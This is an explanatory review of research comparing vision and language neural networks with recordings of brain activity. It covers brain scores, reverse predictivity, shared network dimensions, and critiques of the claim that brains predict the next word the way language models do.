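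Training images seem to matter more than network design. Qian and colleagues cite a 2023 preprint by Colin Conwell and colleagues in which networks trained on photographs of objects matched human brains much better than networks trained only on places or faces. Switching to a much larger version of ImageNet brought no significant improvement. Gokce and Schrimpf saw a similar pattern in monkeys. Networks trained on places fell below the usual curve, and training on handwritten digits barely raised the score. So variety seems to help up to a point, after which more images of the same general kind add little.

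Design matters when data are scarce. In the 2026 study, a network with feedback connections inspired by the visual system scored well after very little training, while transformers started far behind. With enough training, the transformers caught up and could overtake it.

One interpretation is that all these networks find the same solution, which the brain also uses. Chen and Bonner found in *Universal dimensions of visual representation* that widely shared features are also the most brain-like, which supports this. When they reduced each network to fewer than ten of the dimensions it shared most with other networks, its similarity to human visual cortex hardly changed.

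The same result also suggests that the test is too coarse. If fewer than ten dimensions account for nearly all of the measured similarity, two networks could differ in hundreds of others and still get almost the same score. Brain scores can clearly identify poor models, such as networks trained on digits, but they are much less useful for telling good ones apart.

Two further findings count against the idea that networks converge on a single solution. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* measured how much each network's dimensions recur in other networks, and found no reliable link with accuracy (a correlation of −0.04) or with the number of parameters (0.08). If better performance made networks converge, the better networks should have more in common. Qian and colleagues also found that networks of the same design agreed with each other more than with networks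 of other designs, even though all had learned from the same photographs.

The most plausible explanation combines both interpretations. Training on varied photographs leads most networks to a small set of common features, and visual cortex has similar ones. Beyond those features, similar scores provide little evidence about whether the networks resemble one another or the brain.

### Scores in 2026

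In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault writes that networks still explain only about half of the variance in IT, and that scores have hardly changed in ten years. He sees no sign that larger and more varied datasets will close the gap. He points out that if networks were converging on the brain, neuroscientists could wait for AI to improve. He considers convergence the default expectation, so he wants researchers to focus on where networks and brains differ.

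The figure of about half depends heavily on the recordings, however. The table gives the scores that Gokce and colleagues obtained after fitting each mapping on all the available data, as correlations relative to the noise ceiling. The attention-based mapping is more flexible than linear regression. It learns which parts of the network's activity to use, and much of the mapping is shared across the people or monkeys in a dataset. EEG and MEG record the brain's electrical and magnetic activity from outside the head.

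| Recordings | Linear regression | Attention-based mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey electrodes (V1, V4 and IT) | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Human fMRI, natural scenes | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Human fMRI, objects | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Human MEG | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Human EEG, two datasets | 0.45 and 0.25 | 0.43 and 0.26 |

A score of 0.80 corresponds to about 64% of the explainable variance, and 0.46 to about 21%. Scores differ widely between the two fMRI datasets, even though participants viewed photographs in both, so the scores cannot measure only how brain-like a network is.

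One reason is the amount of brain data available for fitting the regression. When Gokce and colleagues used more pairs of images and recordings, scores rose steadily without any change to the network, and adding data had a larger effect than anything else they varied. For four of the datasets, the fitted curves approach a perfect score when extrapolated. Extrapolating that far is uncertain, but the curves make it hard to conclude that networks lack the unexplained half of IT activity. A regression fitted to a few thousand images may fail to predict some activity that it could predict with more data. More brain data improves the fit without making the network more brain-like, though, and it doesn't explain the plateau in training.

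Training networks partly on brain recordings has so far raised scores only slightly. For one transformer, the average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy on the original task fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The improvement often carried over to other datasets, including other types of recording, so the networks were not just memorising one experiment.

Training on video may offer more room for improvement, particularly outside the ventral stream. Gokce and colleagues cite work in which networks trained on video predicted activity in motion-sensitive areas better than networks trained on still images. Many of these areas belong to the dorsal stream, the visual pathway that processes movement and helps guide action. *STSBench* (2026) notes that relatively few studies of this pathway have used natural scenes. It describes an earlier study in which Mineault and colleagues compared networks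 trained to recognise actions with networks trained to estimate their own motion through a scene, and concluded that the dorsal stream is optimised for estimating self-motion.

Höfling and colleagues' high encoding scores with short videos also suggest that networks can predict responses to moving scenes well. But all eight datasets behind the 2026 scaling curves use still images, so the plateau may partly reflect that choice of images. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists are divided over whether large models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work.

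## How much of a vision network is shared with the brain

No two brains are identical, so even another monkey's neurons would not perfectly predict a monkey's brain activity. A vision network that explains half of the variance in inferior temporal (IT) cortex might therefore be a poor model of that monkey's brain or nearly as good as a second monkey's brain. A brain score also measures only how well the network predicts the brain, so it doesn't show how much of the network's own activity has a counterpart there.

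### As close as one brain to another

Jenelle Feather and colleagues address the first problem in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. Their standard is that a network should resemble an animal's brain as closely as other animals' brains do. Researchers choose a measure of distance, M, and use it to collect two sets of distances:

between animals: M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of animals i and j

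between the model and the animals: M(Xₘ, Xᵢ) for every animal i

X stands for a system's responses to the same images. The network passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets and the network's distances are not systematically larger.

This standard can make the same result look much better. Suppose a network's predictions reach 0.72 of the noise ceiling, or about 52% of the explainable variance (0.72²). If a second monkey's neurons reach only 0.8, the network does 90% as well as the monkey (0.72/0.8), even though it leaves nearly half of the explainable variance unexplained.

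According to Feather and colleagues, networks reach roughly 90% of the between-animal level on a classic set of IT recordings and on human fMRI recordings made with natural images. They come about as close in mouse visual cortex. But in part of the monkey frontal lobe, the best networks score far below other monkeys, and RSA shows a clear gap in human hearing. Feather and colleagues therefore want researchers to build new benchmarks instead of pursuing small gains on the old ones.

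They also answer Malhotra and Bowers, who found that networks predict IT responses largely through the backgrounds of the images. IT neurons respond to more than an object's category, so a network that predicts their responses to backgrounds has captured part of what IT does. This is a good reply if the aim is to model IT, but it helps less in explaining how monkeys recognise objects.

A practical weakness is that most monkey experiments use very few animals. With three monkeys and a symmetrical measure such as RSA, there are only three distances between monkeys and three between the model and the monkeys. Even if all three of the model's distances were larger, a standard two-sided rank test would give p = 0.1, which most researchers would not count as a difference. The verdict would then depend on how the researcher defines "systematically larger", because the proposal doesn't define it.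 A network can also pass with one choice of the measure M and fail with another.

### The strictest mapping that works between animals

In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Imran Thobani and colleagues suggest choosing the measure by finding the strictest set of functions that still maps one animal's responses to another's as accurately as possible. They then use the same set to compare a network with a brain. One set is stricter than another if it contains only some of the other's functions. For example, matching neurons one to one is stricter than linear regression because every one-to-one matching is also a linear map.

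One-to-one matching is probably too strict, because brains vary a lot. Even the number of neurons in the human neocortex can differ by a factor of two between people. But a mapping that is too flexible would make every brain area look like every other. Thobani and colleagues therefore check whether a mapping can tell areas apart, using the score

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average dissimilarity between responses from the same area in different animals, and b is the average dissimilarity between responses from different areas. If a very strict mapping gave a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the score would be 0.25. A looser one might give 0.2 and 0.6, for a score of 0.67. If an extremely flexible mapping shrank the two values to 0.1 and 0.2, the score would fall back to 0.5.

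Thobani and colleagues first tested this on a simulated population of networks that had the same design but started from different random weights. Linear regression predicted one network's outputs from another's only moderately well. The units' summed inputs, before the activation function was applied, were almost linearly related across networks, which is the "zippering" pattern that Yamins and Nayebi later built into their theorems. Thobani and colleagues therefore designed a mapping that undoes the activation function, applies a linear map and then applies the activation function again. This mapping predicted the outputs and distinguished the layers better than plain regression did. A far more flexible seven-layer network, trained on a million examples, predicted the outputs hardly any better than the new mapping.

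An approximate version of this mapping also beat regression in recordings from 31 mice, and one-to-one matching did worst. In human fMRI, ordinary ridge regression worked best, perhaps because each voxel pools too many neurons for the final function's effect to be detectable. In people, at least, a linear map therefore seems about as flexible as comparisons between brains require.

The more important change is to test prediction in both directions, from network to brain and from brain to network. Any person's brain responses should predict any other's, so if a network matched a brain as well as another person's brain does, prediction should work both ways. Thobani and colleagues compared human visual cortex with several networks, including topographic ones, whose units lie on a simulated sheet and whose training encourages neighbouring units to respond alike. The networks all scored about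 the same on the usual test, predicting the brain, but their scores differed widely when the brain was used to predict them. Topographic networks with a moderate spatial constraint scored best on this second test.

### Predicting the network from the brain

In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) measured how well neurons in monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex predict each unit in vision networks, using regressions from the neurons' responses to the units.

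Suppose a network has 100 independent units and every IT neuron is a weighted sum of the same 20 units. The network can then predict all the neurons perfectly, but the neurons can predict at most 20 of the units. The other 80 don't lower the brain score, because it measures only how well the network predicts the neurons.

The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March, used 1,320 photographs or realistic synthetic pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and planes, against indoor or outdoor scenes, according to York University's announcement, *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). Another 300 pictures showed the same objects as outlines, drawings or other stylised versions.

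Networks with high brain scores explained about 50% of the variance in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, but many of their units could not be predicted from the IT neurons. When two monkeys were compared, each one's neurons predicted the other's equally well. Muzellec and Kar conclude that the networks represent things that IT does not.

Some asymmetry would appear even without such a difference. A recording covers a small sample of noisy neurons, while researchers can read every unit of a network without noise, so the network has an advantage as a predictor. Recordings from two monkeys are both limited in this way, so symmetry between them doesn't entirely remove this worry. Thobani and colleagues also warn that sampling few neurons may affect predictions from brain to model. A unit that IT can't predict may still have a counterpart elsewhere in the brain.

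Muzellec and Kar divide a network's units into "common" ones, which IT activity predicts, and "unique" ones, which it doesn't. The common units were better at predicting how people behave, and they generalised across species. We would have less reason to expect this difference if the unique units were merely those that a small sample of neurons had missed. The difference might still arise if the common units carry the strongest signals, since strong signals are easier to predict and probably more useful for predicting other things.

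Kohitij Kar says in York University's release that networks seem to succeed partly by using internal methods that brains may lack. The regressions alone can't establish this, because a network may contain many units that contribute little to its answers. Researchers would have to switch off the unique units and see whether the network still recognised the objects.

Reverse predictivity also depends on the number of dimensions in a network's activity, its training objective and its adversarial robustness (its resistance to tiny image changes designed to fool it). The mismatch therefore varies between networks, and different training may reduce it.

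### How each region relates to the others

Earlier comparisons matched one layer with one brain region at a time. Höfling and colleagues add a test of how brain regions relate. They used one person's activity in a region such as V1 to predict a second person's activity in each of 19 visual regions. The 19 scores form a profile for V1. The scores might be 1.0 for the other person's V1, 0.7 for a nearby region and 0.3 for one much further along the visual pathway.

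Each region's profile was very similar from person to person and differed from the profiles of other regions. For some regions, including V1, V2 and V3, the profile also resembled the physical wiring between regions, which the researchers measured using scans of 1,065 other people. The profiles therefore seem to reflect how the visual system is organised, not just the particular ten people studied or the short videos they watched.

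A network layer that resembles V1 should have V1's profile as well as a high score on V1. Features are thought to become more complex along the visual system, so a good model of V1 should not predict later regions equally well. V-JEPA 2, a family of networks that learn from video by predicting missing parts, had the best overall regression and RSA scores of the 47 models. But with regression it predicted V1 and later regions about equally well, and its RSA profiles matched those of most brain regions poorly.

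No model's profiles matched a person's as closely as other people's did, and the models with the highest scores on a region often did not have the best profile for it. For most regions, only a few models had both a top score and a top profile.

The profile test and reverse predictivity may be detecting the same problem. A layer that contains the features of V1 along with those of many later regions can predict V1 very well, because regression gives little weight to features that don't help the prediction. But the extra features distort the profile and lower the reverse score.

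Höfling and colleagues' regression result, in which leading networks predicted a person's brain activity as well as or better than other people's brains did, also looks less impressive given the noise in fMRI recordings. The between-brain score came from predicting one person's recordings from another's. A network's activity has no measurement noise, so a network could score higher for that reason alone. When the researchers averaged the other nine people's recordings before making the prediction, the between-brain score was substantially higher.

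### A small core and a long tail

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner examined what the part of a network shared with the brain consists of. They split the activity of each layer into principal components and gave every component two scores. Its universality was how well other networks could predict it, taking the median across networks. Its brain similarity, a form of reverse predictivity, was how well fMRI recordings of visual cortex could predict it, averaged over eight people.

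They did this for more than 200,000 components from three groups of trained networks. Networks in the first group differed only in their random starting weights, those in the second in design, and those in the third in training task. In all three groups, most components scored close to zero on both measures. Even networks with the same design, task and training images did not share most of their components. A small number of components scored high on both measures, and hardly any were brain-like without being common to many networks. Particular designs and tasks therefore added little to the networks' likeness to the brain.

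The shared components may simply be the largest ones, which are easiest to predict from anything. The correlation between universality and brain similarity was between 0.61 and 0.68 in the three groups. It fell to between 0.29 and 0.40 when Chen and Bonner controlled for the components' rank by size, so size explains a good part of the correlation but not all of it.

Training also affects how brain-like the shared components are. Networks with random weights had components in common too, because similar sets of filters pick up the same regularities in photographs, but brain activity predicted these components much less well. They mostly captured simple properties such as gradual changes in brightness. The most universal components near the end of trained networks grouped the photographs by subject, such as people, animals, food and sports.

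*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, by Florian Mahner and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion with more models and a different method. For each of 162 models, the researchers calculated how similar it found every pair among 22,248 photographs of objects, and summarised the result as 50 dimensions. They then matched the dimensions of each model one to one with those of every other. On their scale, 0 is chance and 1 means that a dimension recurs perfectly in every model. The most universal dimension scored 0.54, so the overlap is real but far from complete. (Repeated analyses of a single model typically agreed at 0.84.)

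When a dimension was universal, people could usually find a common theme in the photographs that scored highest on it. They labelled 4% of the most universal dimensions as having no clear meaning, compared with 78% of the least universal. The more universal a model's dimensions were, the better it predicted monkey IT (a correlation of 0.74) and which of three objects a person would pick as the odd one out (0.76).

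Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions into a more universal half and a more specific half. On the odd-one-out task, where guessing gives 33%, the universal half matched people's choices 42% of the time and the specific half 37%. The specific dimensions therefore matched human judgement less well, but still better than chance.

These findings are compatible with a low reverse score because "how much is shared" can mean several things. Imagine two networks with 100 independent dimensions each. Ten dimensions are identical in both networks and have a variance of 9 each. The other 90 are unique to each network and have a variance of 1 each. The networks share 10% of their dimensions, but those dimensions account for 90 of the 180 units of total variance, or 50%. CKA squares the variances, so the shared dimensions contribute 810 out of 900 and the networks score 0.9. If one of the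 networks were a brain, it would be accurate to call the other 10%, 50% or 90% brain-like, depending on the measure.

The same arithmetic helps explain how Chen and Bonner could keep only a network's five or ten most universal dimensions without lowering its similarity to visual cortex. In trained networks, the similarity rose slightly. They measured it with RSA, which gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. An encoding model can also use low-variance dimensions, so the same cut might lower its score more.

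Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and checked how much of the model's table of similarities the rest could still reproduce. Specific dimensions mattered about as much as universal ones, so what lies outside the core is not all noise. This seems to conflict with Chen and Bonner, who found that universal components tended to be large. The results probably differ because Mahner and colleagues kept only 50 dimensions per model, which leaves out most of the tiny components that Chen and Bonner counted. Many of the dimensions large enough to keep still belong mainly to one model.

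If nearly every competent network learns the same core, that would also help explain why brain scores have plateaued, since better networks would have little more of it to learn. But sharing this core does not show that networks and brains recognise objects in the same way. Höfling and colleagues suggest that both adapt to the regularities of natural scenes and so acquire similar general-purpose features, which different systems could then use differently to recognise objects. Chen and Bonner leave open whether the core is an efficient code for images or a representation of the objects and materials that produce them.

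Both analyses start from a network's dimensions and look for them in the brain, so they would miss anything that every brain has and no network has learned. Such features may account for some of the roughly half of IT variance that networks fail to predict. The models also come from a narrow population. Mahner and colleagues note that engineers built them for tasks that people find useful, and Chen and Bonner's main groups of networks each learned from largely the same kind of photographs. In a preliminary test, Chen and Bonner found that networks trained separately on faces, places or objects still shared some brain-like dimensions, which suggests that the core doesn't depend on one set of images.

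### Do predictive models explain anything?

The neuroscientists Bingni Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether prediction is worth pursuing in an exchange that *The Journal of Neuroscience* published on 11 November 2026. According to The Transmitter, they disagreed about whether models that predict brain activity will help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation has to include the body. A wave of "foundation models" trained on large collections of brain recordings prompted the debate. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among the organisations that released or began building such models in 2026.

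These models are trained on brain recordings, whereas the networks in the studies above learned only to perform tasks. Their training rewards resemblance to the brain, so their success is not evidence of convergence. They could still be informative about brains. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* explains that different samples of neurons from one population reveal the same collective patterns, and that these patterns recur across individuals and often across related tasks. A model that pools many recordings can learn these patterns. On this view, accurate prediction across individuals reflects something real about how brains are organised.

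Someone might value such models without thinking that today's networks are very brain-like, since a predictive model can help researchers design experiments even if nobody regards it as an explanation. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) credits advances in AI with giving neuroscientists better tools and models, and judges that tool-driven neuroscience has produced results over the past decade. But Mineault sees no sign that larger datasets will close the gap in IT.

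*The digital sphinx* (2026), by Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues, illustrates Brunton's scepticism. They connected a simulation of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. The worm's neurons received signals from the fly's senses, and the researchers trained an artificial network to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked very realistically, even though its nervous system came from an animal without legs. The researchers call the result "biologically meaningless".

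The trained connection between worm and fly presumably accounted for much of the sphinx's success in reproducing behaviour, just as a flexible regression can account for much of a network's success in predicting brain activity. But the sphinx had to reproduce only behaviour. Predicting the activity of a real fly's neurons as well would be a harder test, so the experiment is stronger evidence against inferring mechanisms from behaviour than against inferring them from neural predictions. Serre and Pavlick (2025) argue more generally in *From Prediction to Understanding* that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee scientific understanding, even when the predictions are about the brain.

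Höfling and colleagues think that ordinary brain scores may be enough to choose a tool for predicting neural responses, but that a claim to have found the brain's computation needs stricter tests, including causal experiments.

The second question, about the body, matters more for some kinds of vision than others. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that brains evolved together with their bodies, and that models of real brain function would benefit from accounting for this. The body probably matters less when a monkey sits still and looks at photographs, as in most of the IT experiments, than when it uses vision to climb or reach for food.

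## Comparing language models with the brain's language areas

To compare a language model with a brain, researchers usually have a volunteer listen to stories in an fMRI scanner and give the model the same stories as text. They then fit an encoding model, as in the vision studies. Some have concluded from the results that brains and language models share the principle of continually predicting the next word.

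### Lining up a story with the scanner

Stories are harder to use than photographs because words arrive several times a second, while the fMRI signal lags several seconds behind. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) handles this in a typical way. The data came from three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. Their brains were scanned every two seconds, which gave about 36,000 images per person. The researchers gave a language model each word along with at least 256 tokens of the story before it, and recorded the activity of each layer. They then smoothed this activity over time to get one list of numbers for each image.

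The regression handles the delay by using several earlier moments at once. For each voxel, it predicts the signal at time t, in seconds, as

y(t) = β₁·x(t − 2) + β₂·x(t − 4) + β₃·x(t − 6) + β₄·x(t − 8),

where x(t) is the model's activity for the words heard around time t, and each β is a separate list of weights. Suppose the word "fire" comes 10 seconds into a story. It then contributes to the predictions for 12, 14, 16 and 18 seconds. If a voxel's signal usually peaks six seconds after a word, β₃ will tend to have the largest weights, so the researchers don't need to know each voxel's delay in advance. The drawback is the number of weights. A layer with 1,600 units needs 6,400 of them for every voxel, which is one reason for the ridge penalty. Cheng and colleagues tested the predictions on three other stories, which each person had heard five or ten times so that the researchers could average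 out some of the noise.

Electrodes on the surface of the brain, which surgeons implant in some people with epilepsy, pick up activity without this lag. Researchers can therefore fit a separate regression for each delay between a word and the brain activity, including negative delays, where they predict activity from a word the person has not yet heard.

### The claim that brains predict the next word

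*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings: fMRI of people reading short passages, fMRI of people listening to stories, and recordings from implanted electrodes in people reading separate sentences. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, had the highest brain score and accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one dataset. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that predictive processing "fundamentally shapes" how the brain understands language. Models with random weights also did surprisingly well, which suggested that the transformer design might itself be somewhat brain-like.

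Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked for signs of prediction in the timing of brain activity. They first asked 50 people to guess each of the 5,113 words in a podcast transcript from the words before it. On average, 28% of the guesses were right, compared with 6% for guessing "the" every time. The words that people predicted well tended to be the ones GPT-2 predicted well (a correlation of 0.79), and GPT-2's top prediction matched the most common human guess for 49% of the words.

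Nine patients with electrodes then listened to the podcast without being told to predict. Goldstein and colleagues represented each word by a static vector, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the word appears. These vectors predicted brain activity recorded up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. The researchers concluded that brains and language models both predict the next word, register surprise when it arrives, and represent words according to context. They also said that the two process words through different internal mechanisms.

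The activity before a word has another possible explanation. In the podcast, a man throws down cookies to entice some monkeys. A listener who has just heard "cookies" and "entice" will have brain activity related to those words. Since such words often come before words for animals, the vector for "monkeys" may predict some of that activity even if the listener expected nothing in particular. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, argue that such links could produce the effect. Antonello's commentary (2026), *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, makes the same point. Goldstein and colleagues had found that the effect survived when they removed the information in the previous word's vector, but links with words further back could still contribute to it. People can clearly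 predict words when asked to, but it is less certain that these recordings show them doing so unprompted.

### Neighbouring sentences and simple features

The founding study has a more basic problem. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed its three datasets in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* and found that Schrimpf and colleagues had randomly split the data between fitting the regression and testing it. Three sentences from a passage might be used for fitting and a fourth for testing. Brain activity changes slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so the response to the fourth sentence tends to resemble the responses to the other three. A model can then score well just by representing sentences from the same passage similarly.

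To measure this effect, the researchers built a model that contains no information about language. It gives similar numbers to items close together in a passage, sentence or story, and unrelated numbers to items from different ones. A larger follow-up, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), found that this model predicted all three datasets about as well as GPT-2 XL did, or better. It accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in the passage data, over 50% in the electrode data and nearly all in the story data. When the researchers held out whole passages, sentences or stories for testing, the model's score dropped to zero. GPT-2 XL's score also dropped but stayed above zero.

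The new division of the data changed other results too. In the passage data, GPT-2 XL's early and late layers had matched the brain best, but now its middle layers did. The link between next-word prediction and brain score also disappeared among models that use context. It was significant only when the comparison included static word vectors, which had lower brain scores than all the other models.

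Even with a proper division, much simpler features can predict most of what a language model predicts. Feghhi and colleagues measured the overlap as

share accounted for = 1 − (R²(both) − R²(simple)) / R²(model),

where R² is the fraction of variance that a regression explains in held-out data. Suppose the simple features explain 3% of the variance, the language model 4%, and the two together 4.5%. The language model adds 1.5 points to the simple features, so they account for 1 − 1.5/4 of its success, or about 63%. The table shows the shares for GPT-2 XL in the two passage experiments, as the researchers added features one type at a time.

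| Features in the simple model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Position and length of the sentence | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Also static word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Also the sense of each word in context | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Also sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

These features are not all trivial, since static word vectors contain a good deal of information about meaning. The table therefore suggests that GPT-2 XL's match on these passages comes largely from the meanings of individual words and much less from how sentences combine them. Position may also reflect meaning, because in the electrode data, activity at many sites rises through a sentence, apparently as the reader builds up its meaning. Hadidi and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether position predicts brain activity because the brain tracks position or because content changes with position.

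The result for untrained models is clearer. Position and word rate (how many words occur in a given time) account for more than 98% of the brain activity that GPT-2 XL predicts when its weights are random. GPT-2 adds a list of numbers to each token to mark its position, which gives sentences in the same position similar representations even without training. Its units' outputs are also slightly positive on average, so their sum is larger for longer sentences. The success of untrained models on these datasets is therefore no reason to think that the transformer design is brain-like.

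### How far the objection reaches

Samuel Nastase, who worked on the podcast study with Goldstein, reviewed an earlier version of the follow-up in *Open reviews* (2025). He agrees that random splits undermine core results of the 2021 study, but warns against extending the criticism to the whole field. The three datasets include only ten, five and five people, and two use rather artificial texts. He points out that Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King found a link between next-word prediction and brain scores in fMRI recordings from 100 people, without random splits.

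Hadidi and colleagues similarly limit their conclusions. They reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings, and only one had split the data at random. They describe the wider evidence for a link with next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive. The reanalysis therefore removes the best-known evidence for the link but does not show that the link is absent in other data.

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations between models and brains persist when the number of dimensions is reduced, and that they are specific to models trained on human language. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) applied a series of much stricter tests to three datasets and found that no language model passed any of them. However, one of these tests checks whether a model reproduces the pattern of scores across brain sites. In one dataset,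 other people's brains also failed this test, so a model's failure there is only weak evidence about how brain-like it is.

### Larger, better and broader models

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis suggests that networks and brains are converging on one model of reality. If so, language models should match brains better when they are larger and more capable, trained on a wider range of tasks, or trained on images as well as text. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues compared these predictions with 25 fMRI studies published since 2023 and concluded that the evidence supports the hypothesis. A survey of earlier work, *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (2023), had found the evidence inconclusive.

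The evidence that larger models have higher brain scores comes partly from a 2023 study by Richard Antonello and colleagues, in which scores rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in model size. But larger models usually have more units per layer, which gives a regression more predictors. When Lin and colleagues, another group in the review, compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

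Capability seems to predict a model's similarity to the language network mainly early in training. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From language to cognition*, report that this similarity grows as a model learns grammar, then stops tracking capability even though the model's knowledge and reasoning continue to improve. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues similarly found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly a child's exposure to language, came close to the highest brain scores, but their study used the passage data with random splits, so it is weak evidence by itself. The first prediction thus holds for models that are still learning to use language, but not necessarily for later improvements in skills such as mathematics.

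Evidence is mixed on whether training a model on a wider range of tasks raises its brain score. Khai Loong Aw and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out many kinds of written request, raised brain scores by an average of 6%, but this study also used random splits. A second group also found an improvement, but a third found no significant benefit after controlling for model size.

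*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) used brain recordings from 17 people who saw 180 concepts, such as "bird", in sentences, in clouds of related words and as pictures. Some voxels responded consistently to a concept in all three forms. Language models predicted these voxels better than other voxels, even in areas that respond only weakly to language. This held both for models trained only on text and for models also trained on images. It is roughly what one would expect from a shared model of reality. However, the pictures appeared next to the concept's name, so participants were reading in all three conditions.

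### Abstraction or prediction

In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Alexander Huth offer a different explanation for the match. Learning to predict text may give a model features useful for many purposes, including predicting brain activity, whether or not the brain itself learns by prediction.

Cheng and colleagues compared the layers within language models to test whether next-word prediction explains the models' match with the brain. If it does, the layers that predict the next word best should also predict brain activity best. In six text models, next-word prediction improved all the way to the last layer, but the layer that best matched the brain was only 40–70% of the way through.

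A layer's intrinsic dimension tracked its brain score more closely than next-word error did. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe the layer's activity, which may lie on a curved surface. A rolled-up sheet of paper, for example, occupies three dimensions, but two coordinates identify any point on it. In language models, intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers, where earlier research had found that models build abstract features of grammar and meaning. Across the layers of the text models, its correlation with the brain score was 0.88 for fMRI and 0.83 for electrodes. The correlations for next-word error, where a perfect relationship would give −1, were −0.63 and −0.31. In models trained on speech, the correlations for intrinsic dimension were weaker, at 0.40 and 0.29.

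Cheng and colleagues also trained models to predict brain activity, which raised both the models' intrinsic dimension and the amount of information they held about meaning. (*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* describes the opposite experiment, training models to predict brain activity badly.) In *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?*, Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino (2026) found a similar link with intrinsic dimension in people holding conversations in the scanner, both while they spoke and while they listened.

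These results count against the idea that a layer resembles the brain because it is good at predicting the next word. Learning by prediction may still matter, because the text models acquired their abstract features that way. Cheng and colleagues suggest that language modelling is one task, perhaps among others, that is complex enough to require such features. High dimensionality may also help the regression directly, as Elmoznino and Bonner's simulations suggested for vision.

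If abstraction is the cause, researchers should be able to identify some of the abstract features. Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, scored the words of several stories on 65 properties with ordinary names, such as "face", "motion" and "fearful". They used these scores and the activity of a language model, LLaMA2-7B, separately and together, to predict seven listeners' brain activity. The properties explained 2.8% of the variance and the language model 3.9%. Together they still explained 3.9%, so the language model also explained the 2.8% that the properties did, which was about 71% of what it explained alone.

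That makes the match much less mysterious, but the 65 properties are not fully independent of language models, because four such models produced the scores. Those scores did agree fairly well with judgements from 921 people. Both sets of predictors may also reflect how many words a person hears in each two-second period, so word rate could account for some of the shared part.

### The language a model learns from

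Most of this research uses English. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, used brain recordings from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. They compared two models of the same size and design, one trained mostly on English and the other on more Chinese than anything else. They also tested several multilingual models. The table gives some of the brain scores as fractions of the noise ceiling.

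| Model | Training text | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | About 90% English | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | About 55% Chinese | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R | Many languages | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

A different laboratory recorded each language group, which could affect the scores. But both matched models were scored on the same recordings, so a difference between laboratories can't easily explain why their rankings reversed. The two models' training data may also have differed in quality. Guo and colleagues report that grammatical distance between languages also matters, although three languages are too few to establish this.

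LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B learned about the same world, yet each matched listeners' brain activity much better in its own main language. This fits a modest version of convergence, in which a model comes to resemble a brain that has learned from similar text and speech, but is harder to reconcile with the idea that any capable model will reach the same representation whatever its data.

### Expert models and specialised brain areas

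An average score over the whole brain can also hide differences between regions. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) used either an instruction added to the input or further training to make six "expert" versions of each of three language models, one each for sensory, spatial, numerical, social, abstract and reasoning content. For each type of content, they took the brain areas that earlier studies had linked to it and ranked the six experts by how much better they predicted activity inside those areas than outside.

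The matching expert's average rank would be 3.5 by chance, but it was 1.94 in one version of the experiment using instructions and podcast stories. Matching experts did better than chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. Control models with irrelevant specialities, such as the anatomy of zebra stripes, did not show the same pattern. The raw ranks overstate the effect somewhat, because the researchers had searched for settings that worked well. When they repeated the search with the experts' labels shuffled, the average advantage was 0.31 places, compared with 0.55 for the real labels.

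Overall prediction accuracy hardly changed, so reporting only the average would have hidden the effect. The relevant areas lie largely outside the language network, which suggests that a model trained on text carries some information about numbers, places and other people in a form that resembles activity in the brain areas that process them.

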